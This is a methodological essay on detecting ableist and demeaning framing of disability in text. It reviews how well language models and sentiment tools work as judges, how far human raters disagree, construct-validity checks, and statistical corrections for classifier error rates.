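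In the earlier study, Gemini Flash gave ableist comments lower ratings than disabled people did, but in the new study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them the highest ratings of any model. The scale and the selection of comments changed slightly between the studies, but hardly enough to explain the reversal. Test results for one version of a model are evidently a poor guide to how the next version will perform.

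These errors don't cancel out when comparing groups, because the raters disagree about which comments are ableist, as three examples show. A model that overrated every comment by two points would still be useful for such comparisons.

| Comment | Ableism, Indian raters | Ableism, US raters |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.8 | 5.8 |
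| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.1 | 0.7 |

These figures are rough because only three to five people rated each comment, but the participants' explanations are consistent with them. Indian participants often looked for a kind intention and found one in the praise. American participants considered the question about the partner rude to ask anyone, while Indian participants associated it with the fear of being a burden.

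The American models scored the charity comment 6.2, close to the American raters' score. An auditor who used one of these models to study Indian newspapers would probably flag encouragement that many disabled readers there appreciate. Those readers could be wrong about what is good for them, as people anywhere can be, but the auditor would need an argument for overruling them.

GPT-4o and Gemini also gave significantly lower ableism ratings to the same comments in Hindi than in English, and Claude and Llama did so for the formal Hindi versions. Indian raters' scores did not differ significantly between the languages. GPT-4o's rating of the compliment about the blind person's fashion sense fell from 7.7 in English to 2.7 in formal Hindi, where it called the remark a "disguised compliment".

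Translation may account for some of this. The Hindi version of "What is wrong with you?" is closer to "What is your trouble?", which is gentler. But the fashion comment keeps "even without seeing" in Hindi, so translation is a weaker explanation there.

### Anti-autistic language and reliance on keywords

A second line of research looks at single sentences about autism. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,400 such sentences from Reddit, along with the sentences before and after each one. Nine students, at least three of them neurodivergent, attended a session on the history of prejudice against autistic people. Three of the nine then labelled each sentence. The majority labelled 242 sentences (10%) ableist.

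The researchers asked four language models the same question in several ways and scored their answers with F1. A DeepSeek model did best, at 0.59. Llama 3 scored between 0.09 and 0.15. A tenth of the sentences are ableist, so a program that flagged every sentence would score about 0.18, higher than Llama 3.

BERT, a much older model, scored 0.90 after the researchers trained it on part of the dataset. The figure is hard to trust, so it is weaker evidence for purpose-built detectors than it seems.

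An F1 of 0.90 requires that at least 82% of the sentences BERT flagged were ableist. That is hard to reconcile with the high rate of false positives that Rizvi and colleagues report after training. BERT was trained on labels from a small group of students who had attended the same session, so it might do much worse against other people's labels.

The prompted models' errors resemble those of a word list. The researchers examined sentences that every annotator called harmless but the models did not. Llama 3 flagged 42 of these, 34 of which contained words such as "burden", "harm" or "stupid". In one case the writer reports an organisation's view that autistic people are "broken" and then rejects it. Most of the 42 came from discussions within the autistic community. The researchers chose these sentences because the models had got them wrong, so the sample shows what kind of mistake the models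 make but not how often they make it.

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) examined this further in four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models almost always flagged sentences containing slurs, even when the writer was quoting someone to disagree with them. They also flagged "aspie" when autistic people used it about themselves. But they failed to flag sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness, even after the researchers showed them 58 examples that people had labelled as anti-autistic. Telling a model to answer as someone very accepting of autistic people didn't help much either.

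The prompt limited the models' explanation of each decision to "under five words", which left little room to discuss a speaker's identity and intentions. The short explanations are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored these factors, and the pattern of wrong labels is better evidence.

These mistakes cause the same problem for an auditor as a sentiment tool that reacts to "blind". Autistic writers use "aspie" more often than other people do, and they more often quote insults they have received. A model that flags those words will find more ableism in their posts than in posts by people who have never had to discuss it.

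Larger models may well do better. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of up to 20 billion parameters, including reasoning models and models built for safety screening. Autistic annotators still reversed many of the models' labels, though the sentences compared were hard cases on which the annotators had at first disagreed. Rizvi and colleagues also summarise a 2026 benchmark that gives more weight to autistic annotators and again shows that models rely on keywords.

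All of these models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and the four in the 200-comment study date from 2024, so their scores are a poor basis for predicting how a current frontier model would do. The sentences they got wrong are still worth trying on a newer model before using it as a judge.

### When disabled participants preferred the AI

Smith and colleagues got a more encouraging result with GPT-4o. They asked 110 disabled people, all with some training in diversity or disability issues, to mark ableist wording in seven short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They combined these answers into one set of human annotations per story, and GPT-4o produced another. More than 100 disabled people with similar training then judged both sets.

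The participants agreed with 72.3% of the identifications, explanations and corrections from each source. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's set, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent style. Some found the human annotations more perceptive and closer to their own experience, but also wordy, with corrections that didn't always match the explanations.

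This is consistent with the finding that language models are unreliable detectors, because the participants rated only sentences that an annotator had already flagged. Suppose a story has ten ableist sentences and a model flags the two most obvious. Readers could agree with everything the model wrote and never notice the other eight. In *AUTALIC*, however, a model's score fell for every ableist sentence it missed.

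An explanation can also change the reader's mind. One participant wrote, "I didn't think this story was ableist at all when I began", but agreed with some of the points after reading the notes. This is a good outcome for a teaching tool but a problem for a measurement study, where the human judgement is supposed to be independent of the machine's.

The comparison between human and AI was also imperfect. The researchers presented both sets as AI-generated, which stopped participants from favouring the human set out of loyalty. But GPT-4o had drafted summaries of the human explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited against the original answers. The human set therefore combined several people's answers, partly in GPT-4o's wording. A single good writer might have done better against GPT-4o.

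Participants in the 200-comment study were harsher about AI explanations, calling them generic, clinical and judgmental. When someone prayed for God to take away a person's wheelchair, Gemini labeled the remark "extremely malicious", while a disabled participant thought the speaker probably didn't understand why people need wheelchairs. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in that study averaged 12 words, while disabled people's averaged 35. GPT-4o's annotations of the stories included longer analyses and suggested rewrites, so they could offer more help. Smith and colleagues also recruited people with degrees and relevant training, who may have been more receptive to such advice.

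### Disagreement among the people who set the standard

A detector cannot match "the human answer" if people give different answers. The three annotators of each *AUTALIC* sentence reached a kappa of only 0.25. In Smith and colleagues' first study, kappa ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual and learning disabilities. The main annotators of "Don't Patronize Me!" reached 0.41.

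Vague instructions could explain some of this disagreement, but *DisaBench* suggests that they aren't the main reason. Its annotators had an average kappa of 0.31. Using the same guidelines throughout, they agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and hardly at all about pity, where kappa was 0.09. Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people really do disagree about what counts as pity.

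Annotators' agreement on pity was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.09), so a detector's accuracy on pity mostly reflects which annotator it resembles. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace sentiment scores with a detector.

A majority vote gives each text one label, but it can override the ratings of the people the text is about. The 2026 autism benchmark deals with this by giving autistic annotators more weight. Researchers can also publish every rating, as *AUTALIC* does, and report a detector's agreement with each group of raters separately. Readers learn more from the Indian and American averages for the charity comment than they would from a combined average of about four.

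### Scoring the framing itself

Another approach is to ask a narrower question than "Is this ableist?" In 2025, researchers collected 5,000 tweets about disabled people and trained a language model to label each one by its sentiment and by whether it treats disability as a problem with society (the social model) or with the individual (the medical model). They describe the accuracy on both tasks as promising.

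The second label measures an aspect of framing directly, and it can vary independently of the first. Four invented tweets show how.

| Tweet | Sentiment | Model of disability |
|---|---|---|
| "The station finally has a working lift!" | Positive | Social |
| "The lift is broken again and I've missed work." | Negative | Social |
| "Wonderful news, they may be able to cure her deafness!" | Positive | Medical |
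| "His blindness has ruined his life." | Negative | Medical |

A researcher with only sentiment scores would group the first tweet with the third and the second with the fourth. With both labels, the researcher could find out whether newspapers present disability as a medical matter more often than disabled people do, regardless of sentiment.

A text labelled as medical doesn't necessarily demean anyone. "My new tablets have stopped the seizures" describes an individual's body, and few people would object to it. Many insults fit neither the medical nor the social model of disability. The classifier could also learn to rely on words like "treatment" and "access" instead of the text's argument, so it needs the same perturbation tests as a sentiment tool.

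Researchers can score condescension and inspirational framing as separate kinds of harm. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane and colleagues scored eight kinds of harm this way in hiring conversations written by language models. Three of the researchers labelled 60 conversations over three rounds to create the reference labels. Their agreement in the first round was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa), and they then discussed their differences.

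Averaged over all eight harms, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.74, where higher means more harm. The models differed more on individual harms, which the averages don't show. On infantilization, Gemini scored 0.81 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.59, while on inspiration porn, Gemini scored 0.45 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.65. On these scores, an employer worried about software that talks down to disabled applicants would choose GPT-4.1, and one worried about software that portrays them as heroes would choose Gemini.

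## Checks to pass before a gap is read as bias

Researchers who find a sentiment gap can test whether it reflects negative framing before calling it bias. The six checks below run roughly from least to most effort, so an unsuitable tool will usually fail before anyone has done much hand-coding.

All six checks test construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted the idea from the social sciences for research on unfair software. One of their examples is a kitchen designer who sets the height of a worktop by a person's standing height. Even if that measurement is accurate, the worktop can be useless to someone who uses a wheelchair.

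Some American health programmes did real damage by using cost as a stand-in for need. They chose patients for extra help by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A sentiment score is a stand-in for framing, and it too can be wrong for one group in particular.

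Jacobs and Wallach describe seven forms of construct validity. The last column of the table applies each form to a sentiment score used to measure the framing of disability.

| Form | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A complaint about a broken lift scores lower than an insult |
| Content | Does the instrument cover the whole concept and nothing else? | The tool can't detect condescension |
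| Convergent | Do the scores agree with well-tested measures of the same concept? | Texts that disabled readers call demeaning score no lower than others |
| Discriminant | Do the scores follow some other concept? | Scores fall as the number of diagnoses rises |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that didn't go into them? | Low-scoring articles draw no more complaints from disabled readers |
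| Hypothesis | Do the scores support well-founded expectations? | A newspaper's scores don't change after it stops printing slurs |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | A moderator hides disabled people's posts about pain |

They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so no instrument passes once and for all. Validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of an instrument's results. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that poor validity and poor reliability need different fixes. VADER is reliable because it always gives the same text the same score, however badly it measures framing. A language model that changes its answer between runs may have a sound definition of framing and need only a more consistent procedure. Language models need these checks too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's forms to assess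 them as judges.

### Check 1: State the concept and write a coding guide

"Bias", "negative sentiment" and "ableism" mean different things, so researchers should first choose which one they want to measure and write down a definition, such as "The text presents a disabled person as contemptible, pitiable, incapable or useful mainly as inspiration."

People will disagree about any such definition. Jacobs and Wallach call concepts like fairness "essentially contested" because people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what they mean. They ask researchers to state which view they are measuring, not to settle the dispute first. If researchers state that they count "diagnosed with autism at four" as negative framing, a reader who accepts the medical model can see that the disagreement is about values rather than calculations.

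The coding guide gives labellers rules for applying the definition. It must cover awkward cases, such as a slur that a writer quotes in order to object to it, a disabled writer's joke about herself, or praise for an ordinary task. Nobody thinks of all such cases in advance. Norman, Storset and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice*, trained a Norwegian language model to label patients' comments about their doctors as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. They revised their guide after trial rounds, discussed problem cases every week and relabelled earlier comments when a definition changed.

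If two people who have studied the guide still can't tell whether the "bless her" sentence counts, the guide isn't ready. If the definition includes condescension, any sentiment tool that only adds up pleasant and unpleasant words also fails at this stage, before it has scored anything.

Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, offer a simple test of content validity, which is to list obvious expressions of the concept and count how many the instrument recognises. They tried this with programs that identify the subject of conversations with a crisis line. One program compared each conversation with a single typical phrase for the subject. It ranked conversations fairly well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but recognised only 51% of the phrases that clinicians considered most typical. A version that used many typical phrases had the same ranking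 score and recognised all of them. (That was a little too easy, since the test phrases were the ones it had been given.)

For disability, the list of negative framings the classifier should detect might include "wheelchair-bound", "suffers from" and "puts the rest of us to shame". A classifier that misses half the list has failed, even if its overall accuracy looks good.

### Check 2: Change only the disability term

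The next step is a perturbation test using the disability terms that occur in the texts. If those terms alone could account for a large share of the gap, the instrument has failed for these texts.

There is no agreed limit on this share, so researchers should set one before they see the gap. If the tool fails, they can mask the term and test again, or drop the tool, as Rickman dropped DistilBERT.

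The reverse test, changing the framing while keeping the disability and the facts the same, is just as useful. Low and colleagues describe a causal form of validity, in which a researcher changes the thing of interest and checks whether the measurement changes too. In their example, people write about their feelings after either a relaxing task or a stressful one, and a valid anxiety score should be lower after the relaxing one.

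A sentence pair for disability might be "She uses a wheelchair and runs the accounts department" and "She is wheelchair-bound, but she is brave and still runs the accounts department." An instrument for detecting negative framing should score the second sentence lower, but AFINN adds two points for "brave," which raises that sentence's score.

A classifier that passes both tests can still fail on longer texts, because swapping one term doesn't change the mentions of pain, hospital visits and benefits forms, which can also affect the score.

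### Check 3: Have people code a sample

Researchers should now draw a random sample from each group, with the same kind of text in both, and have people label both using the coding guide. The coders shouldn't see the classifier's labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, displayed the AI judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it.

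Some of the coders should have the disability that the texts are about, since a blind coder, for example, may have no special insight into how people talk down to adults with Down syndrome. The report should give agreement between coders separately for each group of texts, each kind of framing, and for disabled and non-disabled coders.

Annotators will probably agree only modestly on whether a text frames disability negatively. Norman and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa between 0.92 and 0.96, but they were judging whether patients sounded pleased with their doctors. For ableist or patronising language, kappa has often been about 0.2 to 0.4.

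Part of the difference between percent agreement and kappa comes from how rare the framing is. Suppose two coders each flag 10 texts out of 100, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 texts, but kappa is only 0.44, because coders who rarely flag texts will agree on most of them by chance. If each had flagged 50 texts and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Readers therefore need the raw counts as well as kappa.

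The check fails if agreement between the coders is close to chance. It also fails if they agree much less on one group of texts than on the other, because their errors could then create a gap. If the coders find demeaning framing at rates that differ only within a narrow margin between the two groups, the sentiment gap must come from something other than demeaning framing.

### Check 4: Compare error rates between the groups

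The coded sample gives two measures of the instrument's accuracy in each group. Sensitivity is the share of demeaning texts that the instrument flags, and specificity is the share of other texts that it does not flag. In the invented example of a false gap, sensitivity was 60% in both groups, but specificity was 70% for the disability texts and 90% for the comparison texts. The difference in specificity produced the whole gap, with 33% of disability texts flagged against 15% of comparison texts.

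The number of texts that people have to code depends on the precision required. To estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / *m*²

Estimating a false-positive rate of 30% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 texts. The coders must have judged all 323 free of the framing. If a tenth of the texts are demeaning, the researcher must code about 359 random texts to find them. A rate of 10% would need only 139, but nobody knows beforehand which group has the higher rate, so it is safer to plan for 323 in each group.

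With 323 such texts per group, the estimated difference between the two false-positive rates would be 20 points, give or take about 6, which is enough to expose the false gap.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely. The 359 texts would include only about 36 demeaning ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of 16 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 369 demeaning texts, or nearly 3,700 random ones, in each group. To reduce the amount of coding, researchers can code a larger share of the texts that look likely to be demeaning, record each text's chance of selection and weight the results to match. They should also calculate sensitivity separately for insults and for condescension, since a tool may detect nearly all insults but almost no condescension.

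The instrument fails if its error rates differ enough to explain a good part of the gap. It also fails if the sample is too small to rule out such a difference, so "no significant difference" doesn't count as a pass. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge marked two language models' answers to maths questions, and the quality of its marking did not differ significantly between them. But a correction that assumed identical error rates put the models 9 percentage points apart, when their true accuracy differed by 0.3 points.

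### Check 5: Compare with a second instrument and with unrelated measures

A second instrument helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. Jacobs and Wallach warn that tools for predicting reoffending will tend to agree if they all use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Similarly, SiEBERT is a weak check on VADER because some disability terms lower both scores. A count of phrases from the coding guide or a classifier that labels texts by their model of disability would be better.

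Researchers should also check that the score doesn't depend on features unrelated to framing. Among texts that coders judged respectful, it shouldn't fall as the number of diagnoses rises or vary with text length. If the score correlates more strongly with the number of clinical words than with the coders' ratings, it is mostly measuring how much a text discusses illness.

Expectations should be written down before anyone sees the results, because almost any pattern looks sensible afterwards. Norman and colleagues did this for their model for labelling patients' comments. The model had an average F1 of 0.86 on held-out survey comments, but they also wanted to know whether its labels measured patients' experience, so they stated three hypotheses and tested them with questionnaire answers and online star ratings.

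The first prediction was that doctors with better ratings would receive more positive comments. Among 46 doctors in a national survey, 22% of comments were positive for the lowest-rated third and 61% for the highest-rated third. The same pattern appeared for 2,985 doctors on a review website.

The second prediction was that positive comments would correlate with higher questionnaire scores, especially on questions about the doctor. The correlation was 0.83 for general satisfaction with the doctor and 0.72 for ease of getting an appointment or reaching the practice.

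The third hypothesis was that patients in groups known to report worse experiences would write more negative comments. Those who didn't usually see their own doctor had 14 times the odds of writing a negative comment rather than a positive one. Poor physical health made no significant difference, so the hypothesis was only partly supported.

These results are good, but they don't carry over to framing, because a writer may belittle a disabled person in the kind of pleasant words that a satisfied patient usually uses about a doctor.

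Norman and colleagues also tested mainly whether sentiment was associated with the things it should be, and not whether it was unaffected by things that should make no difference. Patients with poor mental health had 1.7 times the odds of a negative comment, as the researchers had expected, because such patients report worse care in questionnaires. But low mood could make both the comments and the questionnaire answers more negative. Checking whether patients who gave the same ratings wrote equally positive comments, whatever their health, would have helped to separate the effect of low mood from that of worse care.

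The model was also weak on neutral comments, with an F1 of 0.44 for them on a set of online reviews with 50 of each type. Norman and colleagues recommend dropping the neutral label for online reviews, where the model found only 69 neutral comments among 60,715. A disability researcher couldn't drop the label, because a tool must not call plain statements like "she uses a wheelchair" negative.

A researcher studying newspapers might predict that respectful articles about disabled people will score the same as respectful articles about other people, and that demeaning articles will score lower than respectful ones in both groups. If the first prediction fails, the vocabulary of disability is probably contributing to the gap.

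### Check 6: Correct the estimate and report its uncertainty

Once researchers know the error rates, they can work backwards from the share of texts that the instrument flagged to the share that are really demeaning. The earlier formula for the share scored negative links the two, with *f* equal to 1 − specificity. Solving it for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

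true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests in medicine. In the false-gap example it works exactly:

- disability texts: (0.33 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.30 = 10%
- comparison texts: (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%

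The gap disappears, but this correction uses the true error rates, and a real study has only estimates of them. If the false-positive rate estimated from the coded sample for the disability texts were 25% instead of 30%, the corrected rate would be 23%. If the estimate were 35%, the corrected rate would be −8%, which is impossible.

The 323 texts are enough to reveal the false gap but too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Each point of error in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about three points, because the formula divides by only 0.30. Even if the other figures were known exactly, estimating the corrected rate to within 5 points would take about 2,900 texts that lack the framing.

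Corrected rates are sometimes impossible in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one set of films from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Each group also needs its own error rates. Pooling the two groups in the example would give a specificity of 80% and corrected rates of 32.5% and −12.5%, so the correction would widen the false gap from 18 points to 45.

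Fiedler found something similar with real data. On biology questions, one language model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but two AI judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with a single set of error rates widened that false deficit to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were then too wide to be useful.

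The final interval must account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier that finds pairs of similar comments in peer reviews. It estimated sensitivity from 70 hand-labelled pairs and specificity from 94. It then redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction formula each time and took the middle 95% of the results. The method still assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs. To compare two groups of texts, researchers would calculate the corrected gap in each round.

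A gap fails these checks if its corrected interval includes zero. It also fails if the instrument's sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because such an instrument hardly distinguishes demeaning texts from others. When an instrument is weak, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the formula that gives the most welcome answer. Readers should get the raw and corrected rates, sensitivity, specificity and number of coded texts for each group.

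### Combining a coded sample with machine labels

Correcting a weak instrument this way is odd, because the researcher has already had people code 359 random texts in each group. If the coders judged 10% of a group's texts demeaning, that estimates the group's true rate with a margin of about 3 points, which is far better than the formula's estimate.

Newer methods start with an estimate from the human-coded sample and use the machine labels to make it more precise. Prediction-powered inference takes the machine's result for the whole collection and subtracts the machine's average error in the coded sample. Suppose the machine flags 34% of the coded texts and people flag 10%, so the machine overcounts by 24 points. If it flags 33% of the whole collection, the estimate is 9%. A refined version, which Fiedler tested, gives the machine labels less weight when they carry little information.

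In the false-gap example, even an unlimited supply of machine-labelled disability texts would improve the refined method's precision only about as much as coding 14 more texts by hand. An instrument that caught 90% of demeaning texts and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would be worth having, since it would more than double the effective size of the coded sample.

Design-based supervised learning is a related method from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. A model predicts the human label for every text from the machine label and other information. For each text that people have coded, the method then adds the prediction error, divided by that text's chance of being selected for coding. If researchers coded one text in twenty, each error counts twenty times, because it also represents the errors on nineteen uncoded texts. The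 adjusted labels can look implausible individually, but they are right on average, so researchers can use them in an ordinary regression to compare groups while controlling for topic or length.

The method works however inaccurate the machine labels are, provided that the researchers know each text's chance of being chosen for human coding, every text had some chance, and the human labels are correct. Researchers who code whichever posts look interesting don't know those chances. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, with machine labels that were 90% accurate and no correction, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

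Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four collections of text. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the result of having experts label everything. But on a collection about misinformation, it did worse than using the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

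Researchers can even do without human labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine three or more imperfect instruments and estimate their error rates from the pattern of agreement. This requires the instruments' errors to be independent of one another, given the true label and measured features of the text. With more than three instruments, researchers can partly test that assumption.

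The assumption looks doubtful for disability because sentiment tools tend to make the same mistakes. Several react to the phrase "hearing loss", and the method can allow for that, but they also tend to miss the same condescension. Three sentiment tools share some notion of pleasantness, so the method might precisely estimate how often texts are unpleasant rather than how often they frame disability negatively.

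### When disabled raters disagree

Most of these methods need a gold standard, a set of labels that researchers treat as the truth. But the people best placed to label framing give different answers. Disabled raters in India and the United States disagreed about whether praise was ableist, and the annotators of *DisaBench* agreed on pity hardly more often than they would by chance.

A majority vote doesn't correct errors that coders share. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated coders who tended to mislabel the same difficult texts. Methods that treated the coders' or the machine's labels as correct underestimated the effect under study by 41% to 85%, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. Yet using the majority vote as the gold standard gave an almost exact estimate of the overall share of positive texts. A study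 can therefore report a correct average and still get the comparison between groups badly wrong.

One remedy for errors in human labels is to send some of the coded texts to a panel for a final decision and use those decisions to correct the other labels. Researchers must choose the texts at random with known probabilities. They can favour texts on which the coders disagreed, but must include some on which the coders agreed, since coders can agree on a wrong label. The correct label is then defined as whatever the panel would decide under its rules. This approach is transparent and workable, and a panel of disabled people could fill the role. But the method can't show that the panel was the right one, and any bias in the panel's decisions passes into the result.

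A study can also calculate the gap separately for each set of raters. Suppose strict raters find 20% of the disability texts and 12% of the comparison texts demeaning, while lenient raters find 8% and 5%. The lenient raters flag fewer than half as many texts, but both sets of raters flag the disability texts more often. If one set finds a gap and the other finds none, the study should report both results.

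Researchers can also estimate what share of disabled readers would object to each text, instead of giving it a single yes-or-no label. A remark that three in ten find demeaning then scores 0.3. This records disagreement among readers, but each text needs several raters, and the score depends on who they are. The score also doesn't distinguish a remark that deeply offends a few people from one that mildly annoys the same number.

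None of this helps if raters can't apply a category at all. If agreement on pity stays near chance after several revisions of the guide, the researchers can still measure insults and say so in the title.
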